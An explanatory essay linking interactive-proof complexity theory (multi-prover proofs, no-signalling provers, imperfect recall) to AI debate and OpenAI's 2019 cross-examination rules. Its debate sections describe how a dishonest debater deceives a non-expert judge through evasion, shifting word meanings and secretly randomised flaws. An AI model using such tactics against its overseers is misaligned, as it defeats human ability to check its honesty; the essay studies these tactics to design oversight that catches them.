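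When both debaters forget, nobody has found the exact class. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* gives a lower and an upper bound, both from Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor. The lower bound is EXP with an NP oracle, the class of problems an exponential-time algorithm can solve if it can consult a solver for NP problems. Its questions to the solver may be exponentially long, so one question is enough to settle any problem in NEXP or coNEXP. The upper bound consists of problems that can be written both in the form "there is an exponentially long X that passes a test against every exponentially long Y" and in the form that begins "for every Y there is an X". In the game, X describes one side's mixture of tables and Y the other's. Both forms apply because the value of the game is the same whichever side's mixture is fixed first.

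The judge cannot reach a reliable verdict just by looking up entries. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 towns form a ring, with roads only between neighbours, and there are two colours to use. Because the number of towns is odd, every colouring has at least one bad road, but Alice can use a colouring with only one and secretly choose its location at random before the game. Bob can prove that a bad road exists but doesn't know where it is, so whichever road he tells the judge to check, he catches her in about one of every 2¹⁰⁰ games.

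Feigenbaum reports that the NEXP and coNEXP results hold even when the judge must be right at least two-thirds of the time. This requires the table to hold an encoding of the proof that spreads any error over a large part of the table, much as the low-degree extension spreads a difference between two rows.

### Rewinding a debater

Unlike a person, an AI system can be made to forget, because an operator can save its state and restore it later. Suppose the judge saves a debater's state, asks it a question, restores the saved state and asks something else. When the debater answers the second question, it remembers everything up to the save but not the first question or its answer. In game theory, both answers are moves by one player with imperfect recall. The same applies when someone questions a copy of the debater while the original continues the debate.

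*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts teams whose members can barely communicate as players with imperfect recall. *Interactive proofs with competing teams* likewise treats the forgetful players of 1995 as teams of partners who cannot talk to each other. Mathematically, a rewound debater and a group of partners in separate rooms are the same player. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example from AI testing, in which developers may run an agent in a simulation before deploying it, and the agent then has to act in the real world without knowing what it did in the simulation.

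A rewound debater forgets less than the player in the theorem. It remembers whatever it saw before the save, so if the judge saves late, the debater can fit all its answers to what has already happened. Its answers also may not come from a fixed table, because a language model usually picks its words with fresh random numbers on each run and may answer the same question differently after each rewind.

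The absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle about imperfect recall, shows that tossing a fresh coin at each decision can achieve results that no fixed plan can. A driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The first exit is worth 0 to him, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A fixed plan makes him do the same thing at both exits, so he gets 0 or 1, and choosing a plan at random beforehand cannot raise his average above 1. If he instead tosses a biased coin at each exit and drives on with probability ⅔, he averages 4/3. A judge who asks a debater the same question twice creates this kind of game, in which the debater's two answers can differ even though it has learned nothing in between.

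### Two teams playing rock-paper-scissors

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI, who let debaters question earlier copies of each other in 2019, noticed a problem with how copies randomise. Their rules reward a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same system, while staying consistent with the copies on its own side. They suspected in *Writeup* that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by switching, and feared this would cause strange or unstable behaviour in training. They illustrated the problem with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and neither team can coordinate in secret from the other.

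A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and the game is a draw if both teams fail to match. Suppose each player tosses its own coins, and one team matches with probability m. Its opponents can match every time by always playing rock, always paper or always scissors. Averaged over these three replies, the first team scores zero when it matches, because each move beats one reply, loses to another and draws with the third. It loses whenever it fails to match. Its average score is therefore −(1 − m), and against at least one of the replies it scores that or less.

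This is below zero unless m = 1. Two players with separate coins can match every time only if both always make the same fixed move, and then the opponents can play the move that beats it. So every strategy loses, on average, to some fixed reply. In any pair of strategies, at least one team scores zero or less, and that team could score above zero by switching to the fixed move that beats the other team's strategy. No pair is stable, so Barnes and Christiano's claim is correct.

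If all four players choose uniformly at random, each team matches only a third of the time, and a team that switches to always playing rock averages +⅔. A team whose opponents know its probabilities can do only slightly better than choosing uniformly. One optimal strategy is for each player to choose rock with probability √2 − 1, about 41%, and paper otherwise, which loses about 0.657 points a game on average. Koller and Megiddo had already noted that a forgetful player who randomises afresh at each decision may need irrational probabilities, which a linear program with whole-number data never requires.

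The claim depends on who is allowed to switch. If the four players decide separately, random play by all of them is an equilibrium, because no move is better than any other when a teammate plays at random. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game between separate players has an equilibrium of this kind. But training changes all copies of a debater together, so the team is the right unit for the problem Barnes and colleagues had in mind. More generally, games with imperfect recall can lack an equilibrium, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that deciding whether such a game has one is computationally hard.

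A random draw shared within each team restores the equilibrium. Before the game, the teammates secretly draw one move from rock, paper and scissors, with equal chances, and both play it, so they always match. They average zero against opponents who also match and win whenever the opponents don't. If both teams do this, neither can raise its average above zero by switching strategy.

Such a draw is a mixed strategy in Feigenbaum's sense, a complete plan chosen at random before play. Her theory allows every player a mixed strategy, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a finite zero-sum game with such strategies has an equilibrium. The missing equilibrium in the OpenAI example therefore does not affect the NEXP result. That example lacks one because its players cannot share a secret. An operator could supply a secret by giving each debater a random number before making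 the copies and withholding it from the other side. But a liar could use its number the way Alice does on the ring of towns, to put the one flaw in its argument where its opponent cannot predict it.

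## Two partners questioned apart: multi-prover proofs and NEXP

A judge can get a fixed table of answers from people who remember everything, if two of them take the same side and the judge questions them separately. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced this model. Two parties with unlimited computing power want to convince a judge that the answer to some question is yes. They are partners with no opponent, so the theorists' word "prover" suits them better than "debater". Before the questioning starts, they may talk for as long as they like, agree on a plan and share a list of random numbers. The judge then separates them, and from then on neither can send the other a message or hear the other's exchanges with the judge.

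If the answer is yes, the provers must have a plan that convinces the judge with probability at least two thirds. If it is no, every plan must fail with at least that probability. Ben-Or and colleagues compare the judge to an interrogator checking two suspects' alibi. The suspects have rehearsed a joint story, but they cannot foresee the interrogator's random questions, and they cannot confer about new answers because they are in separate rooms.

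The model was meant for cryptography, which usually assumes that certain computations are too hard to reverse. Ben-Or and colleagues instead assumed that the provers cannot communicate with each other. For example, the provers may need to commit to a secret bit m and reveal it later, without being able to change it in between. They share a random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. The judge tosses a coin and shows the result only to the first prover, who replies with m + r for heads or m − r for tails, taking the remainder after division by 3. The judge learns nothing about m from the reply, because r is random. To open the commitment, the judge asks the second prover for r. If the second prover wants the judge to read the other bit, she has to shift r one way for heads and the opposite way for tails. She never saw the coin, so the judge catches her half the time, and n repetitions cut her chance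 of escaping to one in 2ⁿ.

Ben-Or and colleagues also showed that two provers can prove anything that a larger number can. In 1988, it was still unknown whether two provers could prove more than a single prover could.

### The clause-and-variable test

Suppose Alice and her partner Carol claim that a long formula has a solution, meaning values for its variables that make it true. The formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their opposites joined by "or", and every clause must hold. Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz (2014), in *AM with Multiple Merlins*, describe a standard way to test the claim with two questions:

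1. The judge picks a clause at random and asks Alice for values of its three variables.
2. The judge picks one of those three variables at random and asks Carol for its value.
3. The judge accepts if Alice's values make the clause true and Carol's value matches Alice's.

If the formula has a solution, Alice and Carol agree on one beforehand and always pass. Suppose instead that it has none, and that every assignment violates at least a fraction d of the clauses. Carol hears only the name of a variable, so her plan gives each variable one value and is therefore an assignment. Choosing a plan at random is no better than using the best of the plans she might choose. With probability at least d, the judge picks a clause that Carol's assignment violates. Alice then either violates the clause too and loses at once, or differs from Carol on at least one of its three variables. The judge asks Carol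 about such a variable with probability at least one third, and so catches the pair with probability at least d/3 overall.

The smallest example has three variables, x, y and z, and all eight clauses that contain each variable or its negation. Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so d = 1/8 and the bound is 1/24. Carol can answer 0 to everything. Alice does the same, except that for the clause "x or y or z" she claims x = 1. The judge catches them only by picking that clause and then asking Carol about x, which happens with probability 1/24. If the judge plays 100 rounds with fresh questions, the pair passes them all with probability about 1.4%.

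The test fails if either partner learns the other's question. If Alice knew which variable Carol would be asked about, she could change the value of one of the other two variables in her clause and pass every time. If Carol knew Alice's clause, the two could prepare a separate solution for each clause, since any single clause is easy to satisfy.

The provers may confer between rounds. Babai, Fortnow and Lund point out in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that the chance of catching them in a round holds whatever happened in earlier rounds. Asking the questions of all rounds at once is riskier, because each prover can then fit its answer in one round to its questions in another. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser acknowledge in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that an earlier version of their paper wrongly assumed that parallel rounds are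 independent. Ran Raz later proved that two provers' chance of escaping detection still falls exponentially with the number of parallel rounds, though the rate he could guarantee is slower than for sequential rounds.

The test also relies on the two questions being linked. If the judge drew the variable independently of the clause, the clause usually would not contain it, and the judge would have nothing to compare. Aaronson and colleagues show that the judge can get around this by sending Alice about √n random clauses and Carol about √n random variables, where n is the size of the formula. By the birthday paradox, at least one of the clauses is then likely to contain one of the variables. This saves communication but does not enlarge the class of problems the judge can settle. They prove that any number of provers who receive independent random questions can settle only what one prover can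 settle by answering a single random question.

### Why separation produces a fixed table

Carol had to stick to one assignment because she heard only one question and didn't know Alice's. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved more generally that a judge can settle exactly the same problems by questioning separated provers as by looking up entries in a fixed table, like that of a forgetful debater.

A table can replace the provers because each prover's reply depends only on the agreed plan and the messages that prover has received from the judge so far. The table lists each prover's reply to every possible series of messages, so it is exponentially long.

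Provers can also take the place of a table. Fortnow and colleagues lined up many provers in random order. The judge put each look-up to the next group in the line and accepted only a unanimous answer. Babai and colleagues give a version that needs only two provers. The judge puts all its look-ups to Alice, then picks one at random and puts it to Carol. Carol hears only one question, so her answers form a table. Alice hears all the questions and could adapt her answers to them. If she always answers as Carol would, the judge is in effect reading Carol's table. If the judge makes 1,000 look-ups and Alice departs from the table even once, the judge catches her with probability at least one in 1,000. If the test is repeated 10,000 times and she departs from the table each time, she would escape only about once in 22,000 attempts.

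The judge could not do this with Alice alone, because she would remember what she had said and repeat the same lie if asked again. A judge with one such prover can settle only problems in PSPACE. Babai and colleagues call the difference between an adaptive prover and a fixed table "seemingly slight", but it accounts for the step from PSPACE to NEXP.

The upper limit also follows from the table, much as it did for a forgetful debater. A computer with exponential time can check a proposed table by running the judge on it with every possible series of coin tosses and counting how often the judge accepts, so a judge questioning separated provers cannot verify anything outside NEXP.

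### How the judge reaches NEXP

Babai and colleagues proved that the judge can reach this limit. The result is known as MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs.

A yes answer has an exponentially long proof, and the judge can express the check of that proof as a formula with three variables in each clause. The formula may have 2¹⁰⁰ variables, each with a 100-bit name. It is too long to write out, but a short program can check whether any given clause belongs to it. A solution is a table A with one entry for each variable, and Alice and Carol can claim to have this table.

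The clause-and-variable test does not work here. With 100-bit names there are 2³⁰³ possible clauses, and a false solution may violate only one of them. So the fraction d, and with it the judge's chance of catching the liars, could be as small as 2⁻³⁰³. The judge has to check all the clauses together, which it does in four steps.

**Turning the clauses into a sum.** For the clause "p or not q or r", the product (1 − p) × q × (1 − r) is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The judge multiplies it by 1 if the clause belongs to the formula and by 0 if not, then squares the result. The sum of these squares over all possible clauses is zero exactly when A violates none of them, because squares cannot cancel out. The judge adds further squares that are all zero only if every entry of A is 0 or 1. The judge also rewrites the short program as a formula so that it can be used inside a polynomial.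 This formula has extra variables that record the steps of the program's computation, and the sum runs over these variables too.

**Encoding the table.** The sum has far too many terms to add up, but the sum-check reduces it to a single term at a random point. The coordinates of that point are usually neither 0 nor 1, so A must also be defined there. Honest provers therefore use a low-degree extension of A, here a polynomial in which no variable has a power above one. For a table with four entries, A(0,0) = A(1,1) = 1 and A(0,1) = A(1,0) = 0, the extension is 1 − x − y + 2xy, which gives 8 at the point (2, 3). The judge runs the sum-check with Alice and then needs the extended table's values at three random points, one for each variable in a clause.

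**Testing the encoding.** A fraudulent table might not come from any such polynomial, and then the sum-check proves nothing. So the judge first picks random lines through the extended table, each varying only one coordinate. In a genuine encoding, the values change at a constant rate along every such line. The judge reads the values at several random points on the line and checks that they all fit the straight line through two of them. A table that held x², for instance, would fail at any three different points on a line in the x direction, because a straight line meets a parabola at most twice.

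A table with a few altered entries can still pass, but this does little harm because the sum-check looks up only three random points and will seldom hit one of them. The hard part of the proof is showing that a table that is straight along most lines agrees almost everywhere with one polynomial. Babai and colleagues use a fact about n-dimensional grids. If a set fills at most half the grid, the points that share a line with some member of the set outnumber the set by a factor of at least 1 + 1/(2n). Errors therefore cannot be clustered together without spoiling lines around the cluster.

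**Checking Alice against Carol.** The judge asks Alice every question in the protocol, including those that look up entries in the extended table. It then asks Carol one of those look-ups, chosen at random, and she answers with a single number. If her answer differs from Alice's, the judge rejects. Repeating this a polynomial number of times makes the chance that cheating goes undetected exponentially small.

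### What the theorem needs and what it gives

Because NEXP is provably larger than P, Babai and colleagues could claim the first efficient proofs for problems known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. They caution that nobody has ruled out randomized algorithms that solve every NEXP problem in polynomial time.

The theorem surprised its discoverers, because Fortnow and colleagues had found evidence against it. They built a black box for which separated provers cannot establish even the simple fact that it answers yes to every string of n bits. There are 2ⁿ strings, and the judge can test only polynomially many, so it will probably miss a single exception, whatever the provers tell it. The proof of MIP = NEXP therefore does not relativise, meaning it fails if the parties may consult an arbitrary black box. The judge needs the text of the short program to turn it into a polynomial, and a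 black box does not provide that text.

A formula may have many solutions, and the honest provers, Alice and Carol, have to use the same one. The best known way to do this is to find the first solution in alphabetical order, which takes exponential time and an oracle for NP problems. For a problem in EXP, there is only one computation to write down, so honest provers need no more than exponential time.

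The protocol of Babai and colleagues takes many rounds, but one round is enough. Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto (2008), in *Oracularization and Two-Prover One-Round Interactive Proofs against Nonlocal Strategies*, credit Feige and Lovász with the strongest version of this result, in which the judge asks each of two provers one question and errs with exponentially small probability.

### Partners compared with opponents

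Feige and Kilian's refereed game also keeps two opponents apart, but there the judge can trust any answer on which they agree, because one of them is honest. Alice and Carol, by contrast, may both be lying, so their agreement shows only that they are following the same plan. The judge relies on their having to fix this plan before they hear the questions.

A debater with a memory can adapt its answers to earlier questions, and the judge has no partner to check it against, so privately questioning two opponents gives only EXP. Alice and Carol have no opponent, yet they let the judge reach NEXP, as does a forgetful yes-debater who faces an opponent. The step from EXP to NEXP therefore comes from separate questioning within one side.

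A game between opponents has the advantage of settling both yes and no answers. If the partners Alice and Carol fail to convince the judge, the answer may be no, or they may have played badly. Nobody knows whether every no answer to a NEXP problem has a multi-prover proof.

### When the partners' answers are correlated

Two provers who cannot exchange messages might still coordinate their answers. *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (Ito, 2009) studies provers whose answers may depend on both questions, as long as the provers could not use this dependence to send a message. The chance that either prover, Alice or Carol, gives a particular answer must not depend on the other's question. Strategies that meet this condition are called no-signalling.

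Provers of this kind can pass the clause-and-variable test on any formula whose clauses each contain three different variables, whether or not it has a solution. The clause "x or y or z", for example, fails only for the values 0, 0, 0, so Alice can answer 0, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 0 with equal chances, while Carol's value always matches Alice's for the variable the judge asks about. Every other clause also has a pair of opposite answers that both make it true. Carol's answer taken alone is a fair coin toss whatever the clause, and neither prover's answer reveals anything about the other's question. Yet they pass every time, even on the eight clauses that ordinary separated provers fail once in 24 games.

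Part of this is physically possible, since no-signalling strategies include everything provers can do with shared entangled quantum particles. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) gives an unsatisfiable formula of 24 clauses on which provers who share such particles can always pass the test.

If the provers can use any no-signalling strategy, a judge who asks each of two provers one question can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. To prove the upper limit, Ito treats the chance of each pair of answers to each pair of questions as an unknown. The no-signalling conditions are equations between sums of these unknowns, so a linear program can find the best strategy. With ordinary provers who toss their own coins, the chance of a pair of answers is a product of two unknowns, so a linear program no longer works, as with a forgetful player. The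 program for no-signalling provers is exponentially large, so solving it directly shows only that the problems are in EXP. Ito rewrites it in a special form that many processors working in parallel can solve approximately in very little time. One machine can do the same computation with little memory, which gives the PSPACE limit.

For the lower limit, Ito and colleagues use a protocol by Cai, Condon and Lipton. It starts from a proof in which one prover answers r random questions in turn, which is enough for any problem in PSPACE. The judge sends Alice all r questions at once and sends Carol only the first k, for a random k. It checks that Alice's answers would have convinced it in the original proof and that Carol's answers match Alice's first k. Carol's answers cannot depend on the later questions, because she does not receive them and the no-signalling condition rules out any influence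 from Alice's side. To match her, Alice has to answer the early questions as if she had not seen the later ones. The condition therefore preserves the order of the original proof, even though it does not restrict the provers to a fixed table of answers.

More provers of this kind do help eventually. Holden and Kalai (2019), in *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE*, assemble the known results and add the third row of this table, which covers one round of questions:

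| Provers | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Two, ordinary | NEXP |
| Two, no-signalling | PSPACE |
| Up to about √(log n), no-signalling | PSPACE, if the judge's chance of error is negligible |
| Polynomially many, no-signalling | EXP |

Because of the condition on errors, Holden and Kalai do not rule out that three no-signalling provers could prove all of EXP to a judge who errs a third of the time. Repeating the questions in parallel does not reliably reduce that error when there are more than two such provers.

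These provers also help check the work of a single computer. The judge can encrypt the questions for different provers under separate keys and send them all to one machine, which computes each answer without decrypting anything. The encryption keeps one answer from revealing another question, but the answers may still be correlated in ways that real separation would prevent. Holden and Kalai report a proof by Kalai, Raz and Rothblum that the method is safe if the original protocol withstands no-signalling provers. The machine must also be too weak to break the encryption, whereas separating the provers works even if they have unlimited computing power.

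Adding a second team to argue for no does not restore the lost power. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* shows that with two opposed teams of two, and one question to each prover, the judge can still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Feige and Kilian had found the same limit for one round with a single debater on each side, so in this setting giving each debater a no-signalling partner does not let the judge decide any more problems. The proof uses an algorithm that adjusts both teams' strategies step by step and penalises any that would carry a message. It appears to work only for a single round, because it is unclear how to keep the approximation accurate enough over more rounds.

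## Questioning earlier copies of a debater: the OpenAI rules of 2019

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI debate with people in all the roles. Two debaters who understood a question well argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted rules under which such a judge reliably finds the correct answer. Those rules could then reward honesty in AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The rules they found most promising let each debater question earlier copies of the other, and they claimed that in theory this expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP.

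### Debates about physics puzzles

The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. It took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a firm grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. Ideally, attentive judges would often get a question wrong and debaters would reliably get it right. The answer also had to rest on understanding. A question about slinky springs caused trouble because videos show what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could easily find a compelling explanation.

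At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, for judges hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. They worried that the workers were rushing, so they switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

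One reason was that the dishonest debater could avoid giving definite answers. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the iceberg's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question in return. Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion. They broke the problem down in a misleading way, made claims that were each true, and left the honest debater to attack the framework.

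The researchers responded with a more rigid structure, similar to the halving debates about computations. Each debater divided an argument into separate claims, the next round took up one disputed claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This works only if a liar cannot move the error out of the part under attack, but in practice liars could do so by using ambiguous words.

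### One phrase with two meanings

One of the physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, making the tub overflow.

The conclusion is false. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams. The air's weight is negligible, so the iceberg pushes aside 900 cubic centimetres of water with or without it. Before the air escapes, the part of the iceberg below the waterline might consist of 700 cubic centimetres of ice and 200 of air. Afterwards it consists of 900 cubic centimetres of ice, and the water level has not changed.

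The argument's two steps are that the iceberg's displacement increases and that this increase makes the water spill over. Whether each step is true depends on what "the iceberg" means.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would such an increase raise the water? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes, from 700 to 900 | No, because the ice only replaces air |
| The ice and the air together | No, it stays at 900 | Yes |

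Neither meaning supports both steps. But the liar can claim to have meant the ice alone if the honest debater attacks the first step, or the ice and the air if the honest debater attacks the second. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

With only two possible meanings, the honest debater could ask which one the liar meant before choosing a step to attack. The iceberg debates involved many more. "Displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and it could include displaced air as well as water. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which is slightly smaller because air also buoys the iceberg. The debaters could not settle which meanings they were using within the amount of text the judge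 could read.

The judge could not rule against every vague debater, because the honest debater had the same tight character limit and would be vague too. The honest debater could point out that the liar had used a phrase differently in an earlier round. This sometimes worked, but it was unreliable because the judge had to compare two rounds of an unfamiliar argument.

### Rules for questioning a copy

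Each round begins with a claim by one debater and an objection to it by the other. The round then has up to five steps:

1. The debaters support their positions at the same time, with two to four claims each. Each has 250 characters, which include the original claim or objection.
2. Each debater may then raise any number of objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters in total. An objection may concern a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
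3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. If a debater has challenged any objection, one such dispute becomes the subject of a new round, and the winner of that round wins the debate. In the trials, the dishonest debater chose the dispute, which made the test harder for honesty.
5. If there is no challenged objection, or the debate has reached its limit on the number of rounds, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it.

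Instead of making an argument, a debater may cross-examine by picking an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writing a question of at most 200 characters. A copy of whoever wrote the earlier text, taken right after they wrote it, answers in at most 200 characters. The informal summary of the rules mentions only questions to the other debater, but the wording of the full rule would also cover a debater's own earlier text.

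The questioner may ask the same question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to use. In place of an argument, the judge sees one question, one answer and a note of who answered. The rest of the questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time.

The judge also knows that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and truthful. Clear evidence of a lie should therefore decide the debate, and the judge can accept any claim that both debaters agree on.

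In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy of the liar whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only that of the ice. The copy has just written the argument and doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack. The honest debater then attacks the second step if the copy answers "only the ice", or the first if it answers "ice and air". The liar can't switch meanings later without contradicting an answer that the judge can read.

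The writeup includes a full example about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, of which two are "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The false total counts 5 twice, once among the three primes up to 5 and once among the two "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a copy to define "between" with the signs <, > and =. The copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10", which leaves only 7, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

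### A computation too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues use a long computation to explain why this should help in theory. The computation runs for 2ⁿ steps, and each state of the machine's memory is longer than the whole debate. Alice claims a false final state. She can give only a vague description of the state at the halfway point, because any description short enough for the judge to read fits many states.

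In the first exchange, Bob does not need copies. The starting state determines the true middle state, and Barnes and colleagues assume that exactly one middle state leads to Alice's final state, which is true of computations that can be run backwards. (In others, several middle states might lead to it, or none.) The true middle state and the one that leads to Alice's final state differ in at least one bit. Bob asks Alice for that bit and attacks whichever half of the computation her answer does not fit.

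After another halving, the states at both ends of the disputed part may be vague too. Exponentially many middle states might fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many might fit some reading of the end, with none fitting both. A polynomial number of questions is not enough for Bob to find which half contains the error, because Alice can adapt each answer to what he has already attacked.

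Cross-examination removes this freedom. Bob can ask copies of Alice that date from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state, and their answers cannot depend on anything that happened later.

Suppose first that the copies always give the same answer to the same question. Their answers then form a table with one row for each step of the computation, like the table of a forgetful debater. If the first row is not the correct starting state, Bob shows the judge a wrong bit. Otherwise the table starts correctly but ends with a false result, so at least one row does not follow from the row before it. Bob knows the table, so at each halving of the dispute he attacks the half that contains this fault. After n halvings, the dispute is about a single step that involves only a few bits, which Alice has to state in the debate. If she gives the table's values, the judge can see that the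 step is wrong, and if she changes one, Bob shows the judge a copy's answer that contradicts her.

Alice's copies might also answer at random. Bob then uses a table of their most frequent answer to each question, breaking ties as he likes. This table must contain a faulty step too, so when Alice states the bits of that step, either the step is wrong as she states it or at least one bit differs from the table. Each fresh copy asked about that bit contradicts her with probability at least one half, so the chance that ten copies all support her is at most one in 1,024.

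This shows that the judge can settle problems in EXP. The same search works for NEXP because Bob only looked for a place where Alice's table broke the rules, without comparing it with the true computation. Alice now claims that an exponentially long solution exists and that her copies hold it, together with every step of the computation that checks it. If she is right and all her copies use the same solution, her table has no fault. If no solution exists, every possible table has a fault somewhere. Since Bob knows the whole table, he could even skip the halvings and name the faulty step at once.

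Barnes and colleagues link to a separate document, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*, for the full proof. One reader found the document hard to parse and asked under the post for the theorem to be stated in standard terms.

### Knowing what the opponent's copies will answer

Bob has to know where to look for an error because, unlike the judge in the protocol behind MIP = NEXP, he has no encoding that spreads it over the table. Barnes and colleagues assume that he knows where to look, because the two debaters are copies of the same system. If Alice's copies will answer a question consistently, Bob knows the answer, and if they won't, he knows how likely each answer is.

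The assumption fails if Alice's copies share a secret random number, because they can use it to hide the fault, as in the example of the ring of towns. Bob could still find the bad road in that example by halving, because the colours of two distant towns show which side of the ring it is on. If a table has no such regularity, he has no known shortcut and might have to search exponentially many entries. The proof therefore needs the condition "without secrets" in its title.

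Another reader questioned whether two copies of one system know what the other knows. If two copies raced to solve different puzzles, each would work on its own puzzle, even if it could see both, and wouldn't know what the other had discovered. Similarly, a debater might work out its own case but not its opponent's. Someone replying under the post suggested that the debaters should share their internal computation as well as their trained parameters, for example as two outputs of a single network. This person was fairly uncertain about such details, but more uncertain about whether anything of this kind would work.

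The right to choose among ten answers also hurts an honest debater who sometimes makes mistakes. In the theory, honest copies never contradict each other. But if an honest person or AI system gives a wrong or badly worded answer one time in twenty, an opponent who asks ten copies will get at least one such answer about 40% of the time, and the judge will see only that one.

Barnes and colleagues were most concerned about evasion. In the computation, a copy can only answer 0 or 1, but in a debate about physics it can also reply that the question rests on a misunderstanding. The honest debater would then rephrase the question and, if the copy still refused to answer, quote the refusal to the judge. Barnes and colleagues argue that a liar has to make specific claims at some point to win. A debater who declined to say whether a statement is true should not be able to rely on it later. But an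 honest debater must be free to reject a badly framed question, so the judge, who does not understand the subject, has to tell an honest refusal from an evasive one. The team thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rules.

### Why NEXP need not be the limit

The argument shows that debate with cross-examination can settle every NEXP problem. There is good reason to think that such a debate can also settle problems outside NEXP, which the argument does not rule out.

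The rules treat both sides alike, so if Alice can prove a yes answer with a solution held by her copies, Bob can prove a no answer in the same way. Under the same assumptions, the judge can therefore also settle every problem in coNEXP. If the judge could settle only problems in NEXP, NEXP and coNEXP would be the same class, which most theorists doubt.

Some questions need copies of both debaters. Suppose a formula has 2¹⁰⁰ variables and at least one solution, and the debate is about whether its first solution in alphabetical order ends in a 1. Alice says yes, and her copies hold a supposed solution X that ends in 1. If X violates a clause, Bob names the clause. If X is a solution but not the first, he claims that there is an earlier solution Y and names the first position where they differ, at which Y has a 0 and X has a 1. Alice may then question copies of Bob as he was when he made this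 claim. If Y violates a clause or differs from X before the position he named, she can point to that clause or position.

This question is among the hardest in EXP with an NP oracle, the class that Feigenbaum and colleagues gave as a lower bound for games in which both players forget. Their result does not apply directly to the OpenAI rules, because players in their games may keep secrets and a player with no memory forgets more than a copy does. But it also suggests a limit above NEXP.

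A result about team games by Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk is consistent with this. They studied games in which players with incomplete information act in a changing environment. When all the players cooperate, deciding whether they have a strategy with a positive expected reward is among the hardest problems in NEXP. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that when two teams compete, deciding this for one team is among the hardest problems in NEXP with an NP oracle, a class that contains NEXP and is probably larger. Their theorem is about predicting a game's outcome rather than what a judge can learn from the game, so the comparison is only suggestive.

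### Substitutes for copying people

The researchers could not copy their human debaters, so they designed two substitutes.

The first was backtracking in good faith. If one debater gets an answer they did not expect, both debaters return to the round that the question was about. The debater who answered confirms what they will say, and the debate continues from there, so the questioner can choose a different line of attack. Once a debate finishes without an interruption, each debater has correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as making both commit to their answers in advance.

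Backtracking can take exponentially long if the debaters keep surprising each other, and a losing debater could use it to stop the debate from finishing. The method therefore relies on both people to play fairly and explain their views to each other. Barnes and colleagues considered this acceptable because they wanted to learn how cross-examination works once it is in place, and AI systems that can be copied would not need backtracking.

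The second substitute used teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. The debaters may write notes on what they mean, which both can read but the judge cannot. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has changed the meaning of something he said in round 2 to suit the situation in round 5. She can then issue a challenge:

1. Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes up to round 2 and answers Alice's question.
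2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate, along with the answers from Bob and his partner, but does not know who gave which.
3. If Alice's partner correctly guesses which answer came from Bob's partner, Alice's team wins the debate.

If Bob's answer depends on what happened after round 2, it should look different from his partner's, and Alice's partner should guess correctly more than half the time. The team had not tested this version when it published the rules.

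Readers soon found weaknesses. The rules do not specify what happens after a wrong guess. Even if a wrong guess loses the debate, a blind guess wins half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of convincing the judge should issue a challenge. A liar who would otherwise lose nine debates in ten could win half of them by challenging. One reader called this a fatal flaw and argued that a challenge without good grounds should almost never succeed. A challenge also lets a debater show their partner the whole debate, which might help even if the opponent has done nothing wrong. Another reader pointed out that Bob's partner might predict how the debate would go after round 2 and give the answer that Bob would need by round 5.

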